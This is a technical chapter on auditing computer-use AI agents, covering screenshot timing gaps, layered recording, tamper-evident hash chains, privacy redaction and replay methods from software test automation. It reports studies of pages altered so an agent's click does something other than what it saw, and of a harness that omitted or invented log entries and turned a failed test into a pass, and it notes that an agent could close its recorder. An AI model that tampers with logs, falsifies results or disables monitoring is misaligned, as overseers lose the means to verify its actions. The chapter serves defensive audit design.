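Li and Wang's identical-looking pages defeated a checker that compared pixels, and Xu's check has the same weakness. In 45 trials, the page changed what a click did but looked the same. Xu's check stopped one click, and only because an unrelated animation was running in the browser. In another 45 trials without the check, every click had the wrong effect. Models from OpenAI and Alibaba were about as vulnerable as Claude, with wrong effects in 91% and 100% of trials.

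Xu recommends adding a check of the page's structure (the DOM), which could catch some of these changes. It would still miss a change in another desktop program, or one that exists only on a server. For example, if a colleague corrects an invoice's amount and the agent's page doesn't refresh, neither the pixels nor the DOM will show the new figure.

Two identical screenshots don't prove that the intended element received the click, even if the harness took one of them just before sending the click. When the screenshots come from before and after the click, the auditor also has to consider what might have appeared and disappeared in between.

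*Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents 149 tasks built around changes that happen between screenshots. In one task, a brief message reports a cache error, and the agent needs to click Refresh. Agents that miss the message keep clicking Login. An auditor reviewing ordinary screenshots would not see the message either, so the agent would seem to be repeating itself for no reason.

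The screenshot taken after an action can also come too early. Su and colleagues found that the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle after an action, but 15.8 seconds at the 99th percentile. The waits in OSWorld's official agent scripts range from zero to ten seconds. If the harness takes the screenshot while the program is still working, the auditor may see an unpaid invoice and conclude that the click did nothing.

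The agent's account won't necessarily correct these mistakes. In the trials where Xu changed what the click would do, the agent reported pressing the intended button, since it had chosen the right button on the screen it saw. The agent in the invoice example would likewise report that it had approved 4471, and its screenshot would appear to confirm this.

The agent based its report on the screenshot, so the screenshot can't confirm the report. If the image was out of date when the agent clicked, both are wrong in the same way. Independent evidence has to come from whatever received the click, such as a browser record of which element was activated or the entry in the accounting program.

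## What to record, and how to keep the record intact and private

The software that received a click can provide evidence only if the operator set up recording before the agent ran. No single recording can be used to answer every question about an action, so the operator has to combine several and protect the combined record from tampering and unauthorized access.

### Layers of evidence

| Layer | What it shows | What it misses |
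|---|---|---|
| Input events | What the harness sent, where and when | What the input acted on |
| Image the model received | What the agent could have known | Changes after the screenshot |
| Frame at dispatch | What was visible under the pointer just before the click | Hidden state, such as focus or rows out of view |
| Frame after | The visible result | Slow results, and results elsewhere |
| Continuous video | Events between screenshots | Hidden state and element names |
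| DOM or accessibility snapshot | Names, values and states, including some out of view | Anything outside the structure, and settings on a server |
| Element hit | Which element received the input | The value it acted on, unless the recorder adds it |
| Network traffic | What the program asked a server to do, and the reply | Purely local work, and traffic the recorder can't decrypt |
| File and database changes | What changed | Often, who or what changed it |

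An auditor needs the exact image the model received to judge whether the agent acted sensibly, and the full-resolution screen to judge what it did. The two can differ a lot. Anthropic's sample code would shrink a 1920 by 1080 screen to about 74% of its width, reducing 14-pixel-high letters to about 10 pixels, which is still readable. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) shrank screenshots to 512 by 332 pixels for models that had to judge a whole trajectory at once. The same letters would then be less than four pixels high, too small for anyone to reliably tell 4471 from 4417.

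If a number is clear in the full-size screenshot but blurred in the model's copy, the auditor knows that the agent couldn't have read it. OpenAI's *Computer use* recommends sending screenshots at their original resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels. In that case, one copy records both what was on the screen and what the model received. A zoomed image shows only one region, so a recorder that keeps only that image loses any warning displayed elsewhere on the page.

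Even with a complete set of screenshots, an auditor can't tell which ones the model had available at a given step. Each screenshot takes roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens by Anthropic's estimate, so developers remove old ones from long sessions. An auditor might find the supplier's bank details in the fourth screenshot and assume that the agent still had them at step 40. A list of the images included in each request would prevent that mistake.

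Developers and researchers disagree about whether to keep the agent's reasoning. Anthropic's current models leave it out of their responses by default, but Anthropic suggests that developers turn on a summary to help identify problems. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, deliberately exclude it from their logging system and record the action the model proposed instead. They argue that reasoning text varies between model versions and raises privacy concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. The part of the reasoning most worth keeping is a short statement of the intended target, which an auditor can compare with the element the agent hit.

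Screenshots and structured descriptions miss different things, which is a good reason to record both. Xu points out that some notification banners on a Linux desktop appear in a screenshot but not in the system's list of open windows. An accessibility snapshot can list a ticked row that is scrolled out of view, which a screenshot would not show.

The element a click hit is the most direct record of a binding, but only if the program that received the click reports it. If the harness logs the element it aimed at, the entry will look the same whether or not the page moved before the click landed. A small script in the page can report which button received the click and which invoice that button belonged to.

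Network traffic shows more directly what a click did. When the agent presses Approve in a web-based accounting program, the browser sends the server a request that probably includes the invoice number, and the server replies. The request and reply together can be nearly as informative as a dedicated command such as pay_invoice would have been. The traffic is usually encrypted, so the recorder has to work inside the browser or through a proxy, a program that relays the traffic and can read it.

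### Frames that are missing

A screenshot trail often has one image per turn, and a turn can contain several actions. OpenAI's instructions are to run every action in a batch before capturing the screen. If the batch is a click, some typing and a press of Enter, the trail has no image of the form just before Enter is pressed, which is when an auditor would want to read it.

The operator can fix this without changing the agent. The model needs only the images that help it choose its next action. The recorder can still capture a frame before and after every action without sending any of them to the model, so the extra frames take up storage but use no tokens.

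Messages that appear and vanish are harder to catch. Suppose that a notice stays up for *d* seconds, that frames are *T* seconds apart, and that the notice is equally likely to appear at any moment. If *T* is no longer than *d*, at least one frame catches it. Otherwise, the chance of missing it is

1 − *d*/*T*

With one frame per turn, *T* is at least as long as the gap between looking and clicking. At Xu's average gap of 6.51 seconds, the chance of missing a four-second notice is 1 − 4/6.51, or 39%. If the harness also waits two seconds after each action before taking the next screenshot, the chance rises to 53%. Su and colleagues cite gaps of up to 15.43 seconds on Android phones, and the longest would make the chance 74%. At the 3 to 5 seconds between screenshots that Li and Shi consider usual, it is between zero and 20%.

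At two frames per second, the interval *T* between frames is half a second, so a four-second notice appears in about eight frames and the recorder can't miss it. It would still miss 60% of messages that appear for only 0.2 seconds.

Using the average interval understates the chance of missing a notice, because a notice is more likely to fall in a long interval than a short one. If half the intervals last 3 seconds and half last 10, the average is 6.5 seconds and the formula gives a 38% chance of a miss. The true chance is 46%, because all the misses occur in the long intervals, which take up most of the session.

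Many real notices appear in response to an action, so whether a screenshot captures them depends largely on how long the harness waits before taking it. If "Invoice approved" appears half a second after the click and stays for four seconds, a harness that waits two seconds always catches it. A harness that doesn't wait takes its screenshot too early, and the notice is gone by the next one, more than six seconds later. A harness that waits ten seconds is too late. OSWorld's official agent scripts include both extremes.

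### How much video costs

Lù and colleagues recorded people doing long office and design tasks, to build a test of models that judge trajectories. Their 166 hours of high-resolution video took 11.1 GB:

11.1 GB ÷ 166 hours ≈ 67 MB per hour

An eight-hour day would take about 535 MB, and an agent working around the clock would need about 590 GB a year. Most companies could afford to record everything, at least for a while. An agent's video might be smaller, because its screen is often still while the model is reasoning.

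Separate images take up far more storage than video. Capturing two frames per second produces 7,200 images an hour. If each is 300 kB, which is plausible for a full screen of text, they total 2.2 GB, 32 times as much as the video. Video is smaller because it mostly stores the changes from one frame to the next. But heavy compression can smear small digits, so it makes sense to keep sharp still images from around each action and use video for the time between actions.

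Another way to save space is to keep a frame only when the screen has changed. Li and Shi's system samples the screen about three times a second and skips a sample if fewer than 1% of the pixels have changed since the last frame it kept. In their tests, only about 28% of steps produced any extra frames. They designed this rule to help agents notice videos and pop-ups, and it would be risky for an audit. Xu measured a notification banner in the corner of the screen at 1.1%, barely enough to trigger it. An invoice amount in a field of 60 by 16 pixels covers about 0.05% of a 1920 by 1080 screen, so the rule would miss a change from $1,240 to $9,860.

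Lowering the threshold for the whole screen wouldn't help much, since Xu found that blinking cursors and clocks can change almost that share of the pixels every second. A recorder could compare small tiles of the screen separately, or keep the video.

### What current tools save

Cua's *Tracing API* describes a recorder for software that controls a computer and compares the recorder with the trajectory files that Cua's own agent saves. Bernstein's *Browser / computer-use adapter (computer_use)* describes an add-on that records an outside agent's actions.

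| | Cua trace | Cua trajectory | Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | After clicks, typing and key presses | One per turn | Before each action |
| Interface structure | Accessibility tree, off by default | None | A digest for each action |
| Agent's reasoning | No | Yes | Not in the action record |
| Typed text | In full | Within the agent's actions | A digest only |
| Protection against tampering | None described | None described | Hash chain and signatures |

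If a new row pushed the list down and the agent approved the wrong invoice, a Cua trace with default settings would not show the mistake. The last image before the click would have been taken after the previous action, before the row arrived. Bernstein has the same problem because it stores the image the agent saw when it made its decision. Bernstein also records the intended target, but neither tool's documentation mentions recording which element received the click or what changed in the application.

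Turning on Cua's accessibility tree is an easy improvement that may add the names and states of elements. Cua also lets developers attach their own notes to a trace, so a harness could add the invoice number and the signed-in user. The harness has to get both from the application rather than from the agent's report.

Bernstein limits the images for one run to 64 MiB, about the size of an hour of Lù and colleagues' video. Their median task took 121 steps, so at one image per step, the limit allows about 555 kB per image. That is enough for many screens but leaves little room for a second frame per step.

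### Making changes visible

Months after a payment, an auditor needs some assurance that nobody has edited the record. The standard tool is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. Changing even one byte of the data produces a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the one before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. Altering the fifth entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. Bernstein computes each fingerprint from the screenshot, the digest of the page structure, the action and the previous fingerprint. If anyone changes one byte of a stored screenshot, Bernstein's checking program identifies the action where the mismatch begins.

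Putting the screenshot and the action under one fingerprint prevents someone from, without altering any file, attaching a real screenshot of invoice 4471 to the click that approved 4417. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this sort of swap on agents that answer questions from documents. When the citation and the execution log were separately valid, a checker caught 18% of attempts to move a claim to the wrong place. When one fingerprint covered the claim, its source and the steps that produced it, the checker caught 99%. An intact record can still support a wrong conclusion, though. In another test, the checker accepted all 16 claims that shared words with their sources but did not follow from them.

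A chain of fingerprints alone doesn't stop whoever holds the log from editing an entry and recomputing the fingerprints from there on. Digital signatures stop anyone without the signing key from doing this, but the operator usually has the key. The remedy is to deposit the latest fingerprint with someone else at regular intervals. The operator then can't change anything recorded before the last deposit without creating a mismatch with the deposited fingerprint.

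Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches and combine the events' fingerprints in pairs, repeating this with the results until one fingerprint remains. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, an auditor needs only seven other fingerprints to confirm that a batch of 100 events contains a given one. The system publishes each batch's final 32-byte fingerprint on a public blockchain, at a measured cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. It added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and it detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests.

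Most companies don't need the blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and they recommend public deposits for disputes between organizations that never agreed on whom to trust. They also warn that once an attacker controls the machine, new entries can be false from the start. More frequent deposits protect more of the earlier history but don't prevent false entries.

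The times in the record can also be wrong even if nobody tampers with them. Suppose the accounting server logs a colleague's new invoice at 10:02:14.8 and the harness logs the agent's click at 10:02:14.9. If the two clocks can differ by 0.3 seconds, the auditor can't tell which came first, and so can't tell which row was under the pointer. Every machine should set its clock from the same source, and the recorder should log any remaining difference.

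Bindschaedler and colleagues also number the events, which gives a reliable order within one log but not between that log and the server's. An identifier in both logs would let an auditor match the click to its server entry even if the clocks disagree.

### Why a sealed log can still be incomplete

A hash chain protects entries once they are written, but it can't reveal that an entry is missing because it was never written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a coding agent whose harness kept a hash chain over its own log. They made the harness leave out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain verified in all 28 runs, while a separate log kept outside the harness exposed the tampering each time.

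Harnesses also lose log entries without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejects any reply that contains more than one tool call and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, its logs were missing calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though nothing in those logs looks wrong. Computer-use agents routinely request several actions at once, so an auditor should check how their harness logs a batch that it rejects or only partly carries out.

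Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for keeping a second log. Dai and colleagues copied 115 logs and made one change in each copy. The model that was best at telling the copies from the originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

They propose a second recorder, placed at two points the harness cannot bypass. One part records everything that passes between the harness and the model, and the other records the programs the harness starts and the files it changes. A script then checks each log against the other for entries the harness may have omitted or invented. In runs with a model they had not used before, and with the rules fixed in advance, the script caught 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms about invented entries in 84 clean logs. The second log needed about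 as much space as the first.

Auditors need to record both the model traffic and what happens on the computer. In one test, a harness changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the traffic log, so the log showed only the false result. A recorder on the computer's side captured the program's real exit code, a number that indicates success or failure, which revealed the change in all 11 relevant runs. A harness for a computer-use agent could similarly give the model an altered screenshot, which only a recorder that captures the display independently would reveal.

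These experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to tasks done on a screen. The case for a second recorder doesn't depend on those rates, and it is especially strong for an agent that controls a desktop, because such an agent might be able to close a recording program or delete its files. A recorder outside the agent's virtual machine avoids that risk. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

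The AI provider may hold another copy of the traffic. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls, and every one matched their own log exactly. But Anthropic deletes screenshots from its systems within 30 days by default, according to its article *What personal data will be processed by Computer use?*

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an example of what a second record can and can't prove. A company's signed agent log contains three emails with attachments, and the signatures are valid. The company's mail gateway, which every outgoing email must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account. This proves that the log doesn't include every email sent from that account. It doesn't prove that the agent sent the fourth, because a person could have used the same account. Giving the agent its own login would settle who sent the email,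 and would also settle who was responsible for an invoice.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that each organization name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. For payments, the natural choice is the system of record, the application whose entries count as the authoritative account of a transaction. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging. These duties begin in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others, but Zhao and colleagues note that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

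### Secrets and bystanders

A recorder that captures everything will include information that no auditor should have. The invoice list shows the names and debts of suppliers who have nothing to do with the task, and a chat message from a colleague may pop up. The suppliers and the colleague didn't instruct the agent, and they probably don't know that it is recording them.

Password fields usually show dots, so screenshots don't reveal the password, but the input log contains it in plain text. Cua records only the length of clipboard contents but records typed text in full. Its suggested privacy setting turns off screenshots but continues to log actions, which would remove most of the evidence and still keep the password. Logs that include the prompt can also contain passwords, because Anthropic tells developers to put login details there if Claude needs to sign in.

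Auditors hardly ever need the passwords an agent types, so the recorder should never store them. Bernstein stores a hash of the typed text instead of the text. An auditor who suspects that the agent typed "4471" can hash that number and compare the results. But anyone who can read the record can recover a four-digit PIN by hashing all 10,000 possibilities, unless the hash also includes a secret key. For password fields, it is safer to record only that the agent typed something.

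Bystanders' data is harder to handle, because software first has to find it. To test how well models do this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,080 screenshots from 241 agent trajectories on Android phones and PCs for *GUIGuard-Bench*. People drew a box around every private item and labelled its category, its risk level and whether the agent needed it for the task. The researchers then tested how well eight models could reproduce the boxes and labels.

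| Average of eight models | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly decided whether a screenshot contained private data | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Found each private item | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Found the item and labelled it correctly in every respect | 8.8% | 0.6% |

On this evidence, automatic redaction would leave most private items on a PC screen exposed. The middle row is a somewhat harsh test of redaction, because a model got credit only if its box closely matched the human one. A box that was too large would fail but still hide the text. Even so, a company that used such a model to redact its recordings would need people to check the results.

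Redaction also destroys evidence. Wang and colleagues measured its effect on agents by hiding private items in 970 Android screenshots and asking models to find the right place to click. With black boxes over the private items, the accuracy of three general-purpose models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba fell from about 97% to between 71% and 78%. Replacing the private text with other text lowered accuracy about as much, to between 73% and 79%. Auditors have a different task, identifying what a click hit, but they will probably also struggle with many of the images in which the models could no longer find the target.

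In the invoice example, if the redaction software hides invoice numbers, suppliers and amounts, the screen with invoice 4471 open looks the same as the screen with invoice 4417 open. The auditor can still recognize the warning about bank details but can't tell the right payment from the wrong one.

A more careful rule would hide only what the task doesn't require, which is the purpose of Wang and colleagues' label for necessary data. If the agent's task is to pay invoice 4471, this rule leaves that row visible and hides all the others. If the agent then approves 4417 by mistake, the software has hidden the row that proves it. Knowing the task in advance isn't enough to decide what to hide, because the data an audit needs depends on what went wrong.

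It is therefore better to encrypt the full recording and redact only the copies that people read. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own encryption key, so an operator can open three events for an auditor and keep the other 997 closed. Anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can open every event in it. Separate keys don't protect bystanders who appear in the opened screenshots, so the operator would still have to redact those images by hand.

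A redacted image no longer matches its original fingerprint, so the auditor needs other proof that the operator hid only what it says it hid. One option is to fingerprint small tiles of the screenshot separately, so that the visible tiles can still be checked. Another is to have a trusted person compare the original with the redacted version. Replacing each supplier's name with a consistent label, such as "Supplier A", preserves more information than blacking it out, because the auditor can still see whether two screens show the same supplier. How long to keep the originals and who may open them are matters for company policy.

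### A minimum record for one action

Here is an invented record of the click that approved the wrong invoice after a new row moved the list. The last column shows which entries the harness could have falsified.

| Field | Entry | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Run 88, turn 9, action 1 of 1 | Harness |
| Instruction | "Pay invoice 4471, for $1,240" | Model-traffic recorder |
| Image the model received | 1330 × 864 pixels, captured 10:02:08.41, hash 9c41… | Model-traffic recorder |
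| Requested action | left_click (612, 418), no modifier keys | Model-traffic recorder |
| Stated target | Approve button for invoice 4471 | Model-traffic recorder |
| Input sent | Left click at (695, 475), 10:02:14.92 | Operating system |
| Frame at dispatch | 1512 × 982 pixels, captured 10:02:14.87, hash 27be… | Screen recorder |
| Element hit | Approve button, row for invoice 4417, $9,860 | Browser |
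| Account | Agent's own login, northern subsidiary | Accounting program |
| Frame after | Captured 10:02:16.90, hash e05d… | Screen recorder |
| Change in the system of record | 4417 from pending to approved, $9,860, 10:02:15.31 | Accounting program |
| Clock difference | Server 0.04 seconds ahead, give or take 0.02 | Screen recorder |
| Privacy | Full frames encrypted; no typed text | Screen recorder |
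| Seal | Previous hash 71fa…, this hash b3c8…, signature | Screen recorder |

An auditor can work out what happened from five of these rows. The agent aimed at 4471, the browser recorded a click on the button for 4417, and the accounting program approved 4417. The image the model received and the frame at dispatch show that the list moved in between.

The minimum record omits video and full DOM snapshots because the browser and the accounting program already supply the facts that matter for this click. Video and snapshots become more important when the programs can't supply those facts, as with an old desktop application that keeps no history. The frame at dispatch may then be the best evidence of what the agent clicked, and the auditor should treat hidden state as unknown.

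The harness can't identify important actions by input type, so it can't save this much detail only for them. A workable compromise is to record every action in full, and later delete the images for actions that changed nothing in any system of record. This could delete an image that matters. Clicking "Don't show this again" on the warning about bank details, for example, may change only a browser setting.

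At 300 kB per image and three images per action, a task of 121 actions produces about 109 MB, well over Bernstein's limit. An operator who sets such a limit also has to decide what happens when the agent reaches it. If the agent keeps acting without a recorder, the unrecorded actions will all come at the end of long tasks, which is often when an agent submits, sends or pays. The safer default is to stop the agent until the recorder is working again.

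## Replaying a session: lessons from software test automation

An auditor with a good record of a session can play it back or re-execute it, and developers call both "replay". Playback shows the stored recording without running anything, so it can prove only what the recorder captured. Re-execution sends the recorded input events to a live or restored system, so it shows what those inputs do now.

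The two can give opposite impressions of the same click. When a new row pushed the invoice list down, the click meant for invoice 4471 approved 4417, for $9,860. The program then removed 4417 from the list, which moved 4471 back into the second row. If an auditor now sends the same click to the live program, it will approve 4471 for $1,240, as the clerk asked. Re-execution would make the agent look competent and also trigger a real payment.

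Software testers have been automating clicks since the early 1990s, mainly to check that a new version of a program still works. Much of what they have learned is about how replaying those clicks can go wrong.

### Watching a recording

*Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness for agents that use tools, uses "replay" to mean playback. The harness adds each event to a timeline, and a developer can step through the model's outputs, the permission decisions and the tool calls. If the harness refuses or cancels a call, the timeline must include the decision and a final "cancelled" status, so nobody mistakes the call for one that ran.

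Session replay tools, which website owners use to study their visitors, capture more of a web page than video does. They typically save the page's structure once and then save each change to it, along with the pointer's movements. A player rebuilds the page from this data, so the auditor can search its text or read a label that was out of view. But if the tool saved only the web addresses of images and style sheets, the player may load the current versions instead of the original ones. The layout can then shift, and the pointer may appear over a button it never touched.

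Playwright's trace viewer organizes a recorded session by action and can show the page's structure before each action, at the moment of the input and afterwards. An ordinary screenshot trail lacks the middle snapshot. The viewer works only for sessions that ran through Playwright, and a desktop program has no page structure to save.

An auditor can also apply a new rule to an old recording. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a system for building agent benchmarks from sensor logs, calls this "trajectory rescoring." A fixed evaluator scores the stored messages, calls and outputs without running the model again. Recomputing the expected answers from the source data is a separate step, so a researcher can tell whether a disputed score comes from the answer key or the scoring. If a company lowered its approval limit from $1,000 to $500, an auditor could rescore the past year's payments, provided the record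 included the amounts.

### Three ways to find the button again

To replay a click, a tool has to find the target again. *Visual GUI testing in practice* (Garousi, Afzal and colleagues, 2020) divides testing tools into three generations. The first used fixed coordinates, the second used properties of interface elements, and the third uses image recognition.

*RERAN*, by Gomez, Neamtiu and colleagues, shows how well coordinates can work when nothing on the screen moves. Their Android tool recorded the raw events from the touchscreen and several sensors and sent them back with the original timing. One swipe consisted of 54 events within 179 milliseconds, and if the events arrived too slowly, the phone treated the swipe as a series of presses. The tool could replay 86 of the 100 most popular free apps of 2012. Four of the other 14 needed a sensor it couldn't record, such as the camera or microphone.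 The remaining ten, mostly games, had random or changing content.

A coordinate has no connection to the button, so if the button moves, the tool clicks whatever is now at that position and continues without reporting an error.

Second-generation tools such as Selenium, which is widely used to test websites, store a locator instead. This is a rule for finding an element, such as its ID, its label or its path through the page's structure. During re-execution, the tool looks for an element that fits the rule and clicks it wherever it now is. Barista, an Android tool by Fazzini, Freitas and colleagues (2016), in *From Manual Android Tests to Automated and Platform Independent Test Scripts*, chooses among three kinds of locator:

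1. If the element has an ID that no other element on the screen shares, Barista uses the ID.
2. Otherwise, it uses the element's path, such as the second button in the second row of a table.
3. If the window closes before Barista can read the path, it uses the element's type and text.

Volunteers recorded 215 tests with Barista, and 97.2% worked when the researchers ran them on the same device. Apart from tests that contained a user's mistake, they also worked on seven other phones, with few exceptions. In one exception, three of the phones displayed an extra item in a list, so a test that should have selected the last item selected the one before it. A path that identifies an item by its position can select the wrong item when the list changes, much as a coordinate can.

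If a developer renames the ID, no element fits the locator's rule, and the tool stops with an error. If several elements fit, Selenium takes the first one in the page's structure, which may be the wrong one. *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a script that enters the ages of two children on a travel website. After the script sets the first child's age, that child's menu can stay in the page for a moment. When the script looks for "7 years old" for the second child, it may find the option in the first child's menu, which then disappears, so the click fails. If the menu stayed slightly longer, the script might change the wrong child's age.

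Third-generation tools such as Sikuli and JAutomate store a picture of the target and search the screen for it. They work with any program that has a visible interface, including old ones with no structure to read. But Garousi and colleagues found that the tools sometimes couldn't find small images, and that a script could click the wrong place on a computer with a different screen resolution. Sikuli also accepts an approximate match, so a picture of the row for invoice 4471 might match the row for 4417.

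Here is what might happen to a recorded click on the Approve button for invoice 4471 after various changes:

| Change since the recording | Coordinates | Locator | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new row moves the list | Clicks another invoice | Works with the invoice number; picks the wrong row if it counts rows | May match the button in any row |
| "Approve" becomes "Authorise" | Works | Fails if it uses the label | May fail |
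| The button gets a new ID | Works | Fails if it uses the ID | Works |
| The button gets a new colour | Works | Works | May fail |
| The screen has a different resolution | Clicks the wrong place | Works | May fail or click the wrong place |

Testers mostly complain about failures that stop a run, because they have to repair them. An auditor should worry more about clicks on the wrong target, because the run can still finish normally.

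### How often recordings break

In *Why do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella (2016) recorded tests on early versions of popular web applications and ran them on later versions, repairing each test when it broke so that they could continue. Fragile locators caused 73.6% of the 1,065 breakages they analysed across 453 versions. This figure doesn't show how likely a given test was to break.

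Newer testing tools still have the problem. Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBreak*, searched 359 open-source projects that use Playwright or Cypress, a similar tool, and found 9,572 changes to locators. Developers sometimes change a locator that still works, so the researchers tested 580 of the changes. They ran each updated test on the updated program, then restored only the old locator and ran the test again. It failed in 449 cases, or 77%. More than half of those failures came from one of the four projects tested, and the failure rate across the other three was 62%.

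Their attempt to rebuild old software is just as relevant to an audit. They tried to set up the ten projects with the most locator changes and succeeded with only four, because the others lacked documentation or needed components or settings that were no longer available. These projects were public and had their full history online, whereas an auditor who wants to rebuild a commercial accounting program as it was last March will usually have less to work with.

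Replay is even harder on live websites. Zhang and colleagues took 2023 recordings of people doing tasks on 120 well-known sites and ran them about a year and a half later. All 120 failed. They repaired every one, and about six months later 98 failed again. They had chosen the longest task for each site, so shorter recordings would probably have done better. Poor locators contributed to 99 of the original failures, but better locators alone would not have fixed the 42 recordings that contained outdated input, such as a fixed date, or the 30 that no longer matched the steps the site required.

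Length matters because one missing element can stop a whole run. Molnar (2017), in *An Initial Study on Ideal GUI Test Case Replayability*, generated nearly a million short tests for 30 versions of two desktop programs, then worked out which could still run on later versions. Older and longer tests were more likely to be beyond repair, even though the longest had only five steps. If each step's target survives an update with probability *p*, independently of the others, a recording of *n* steps survives with probability

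*p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.99, a five-step recording survives 95% of the time. The office and design tasks that Lù and colleagues recorded had a median length of 121 steps, and a recording that long survives only 30% of the time. The real figure may be higher, because many steps in a long session use the same few buttons.

### Storing more than one locator

Locators and images often break for different reasons. Coppola, Ardito and Torchiano (2019), in *Fragility of Layout-Based and Visual GUI Test Scripts*, wrote the same 15 tests twice for a university's mobile app, once with locators and once with images. Over the app's later releases, 7 of the locator tests and 9 of the image tests needed at least one repair.

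| Cause of the repair | Locator tests | Image tests |
|---|---|---|
| Text changed | 5 | 3 |
| Graphics changed | 0 | 5 |
| Elements moved | 0 | 2 |
| Element replaced by another type | 2 | 0 |
| Element added or removed | 1 | 1 |
| App behaved differently | 2 | 2 |

One app and 15 tests are too few to establish which method is better. Changes to text or to the app's behaviour broke both kinds of test, but new graphics and moved elements broke only image tests, and replaced elements broke only locator tests. Because one method sometimes survives a change that breaks the other, it makes sense to store several descriptions of each target. *Using Multi-Locators to Increase the Robustness of Web Test Cases* (Leotta, Stocco and colleagues, 2015) proposed this approach for web testing. For the invoice click, a recorder could save the button's ID, label, path and coordinates, a small picture of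 the button, and the invoice number in its row.

Testers want several locators so that if one fails, they can use another. Auditors can also compare the locators. If the path leads to the second row and the invoice number leads to the third, the list has changed, and the replay tool should stop and report the conflict instead of choosing a row.

Similar comparisons can help an auditor find an old button in a new version of the program. Molnar's *A Heuristic Process for GUI Widget Matching Across Application Versions* (2017) describes a method that first pairs the windows of the two versions, then pairs the elements inside them using rules that compare properties such as type, text and icon. It tries the most reliable rules first. If it pairs two windows wrongly, it can't match any of the elements inside them correctly.

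*EchoPath* (2026) applies some of these ideas to agents. Its recorder saves an observation before and after each action, along with the context needed to interpret the coordinates, so a later replay doesn't depend on the same button being at the same point.

### Waiting for the screen instead of the clock

Even a perfect locator fails if the tool looks for an element before it appears. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Record and Replay*, recorded nine common tasks in the messaging app WeChat, using a tool that stores locators and the time between actions. When they replayed the tasks on the same phone, only five worked, because the internet connection was sometimes slower than during the recording. Three other phones completed one, three and six of the tasks. Slower phones took longer to draw each screen, so the next action arrived too early.

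WeChat's developers usually dealt with this by making the waits much longer:

| Wait between actions | Tasks that worked | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 11% | 23 seconds |
| Twice as long | 33% | 49 seconds |
| Five times as long | 77% | 112 seconds |
| Ten times as long | 100% | 218 seconds |

Feng and colleagues instead trained a small image model to recognize when a screen has finished loading, and had the replay tool wait for that. The tool completed all 23 tasks in a later test, on the same phone and on others, in less time than the fixed waits took.

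A screen that has finished loading may still be the wrong one, so an auditor should have the replay tool wait for a more specific condition, such as an enabled Approve button in the row for invoice 4471.

Testers can always prefer a replay that waits for the screen to be ready before each step, but an auditor sometimes can't. If the agent clicked before the page had settled, a replay that waits will remove the error the auditor is looking for. A recorder should therefore also keep the original times, so that the auditor can use them to investigate a timing problem and wait for the screen when the only question is what a series of steps does.

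### What a faithful re-execution needs

The state of a program after each step depends on more than the agent's input:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = F(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *e*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state before the step, *a*ₜ is the agent's input, and *e*ₜ is everything else that reaches the program, such as server replies, the time of day, random numbers and other people's work. An action log contains only the *a* terms. To reproduce a session exactly, an auditor also needs the starting state and all the *e* terms, which in practice means:

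- a restored snapshot of the computer and of any database it uses
- the original clock times and random numbers
- the recorded network replies, delivered at the same points in the session
- a barrier that keeps every new request away from the real accounting server and bank

Garousi and colleagues repeatedly ran tests on a train-ticket system without a snapshot. One series stopped during the fifth run because no journeys were left for the test's 6 p.m. departure time. Earlier runs may have used up the journeys, or the time may have passed, but either way the fifth run didn't start from the same state as the first.

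Deterministic replay systems meet most of these conditions for the programs they record. One of the best known is rr, which developers at Mozilla built to find faults in the Firefox browser. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes how rr draws a boundary around a group of running programs and records everything that crosses it. Most of what it records is the results of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to read a file, check the time or use the network. rr also records exactly when each interruption arrived. It runs only one thread (one stream of instructions) at a time, because threads running simultaneously can affect each other in unpredictable ways.

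During replay, the program runs again from the start. When it reaches a system call, rr skips the call and supplies the recorded result. The program doesn't open files or send messages, so replaying a browser session that includes a payment can't pay the supplier twice.

This kind of replay could recover facts that no screenshot shows. It reproduces the programs' memory almost exactly, so an auditor could stop the browser when Enter arrived and check whether Confirm or Cancel had the focus. For programs that do little work in parallel, recording and replay take less than twice the normal time, but highly parallel programs slow down much more.

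The replay includes the accounting server's replies but can't show how the server produced them, because the server is outside the boundary. O'Callahan and colleagues also assume that the recorded programs won't try to interfere with the recording. An auditor may not want to assume this about an agent with full control of a computer.

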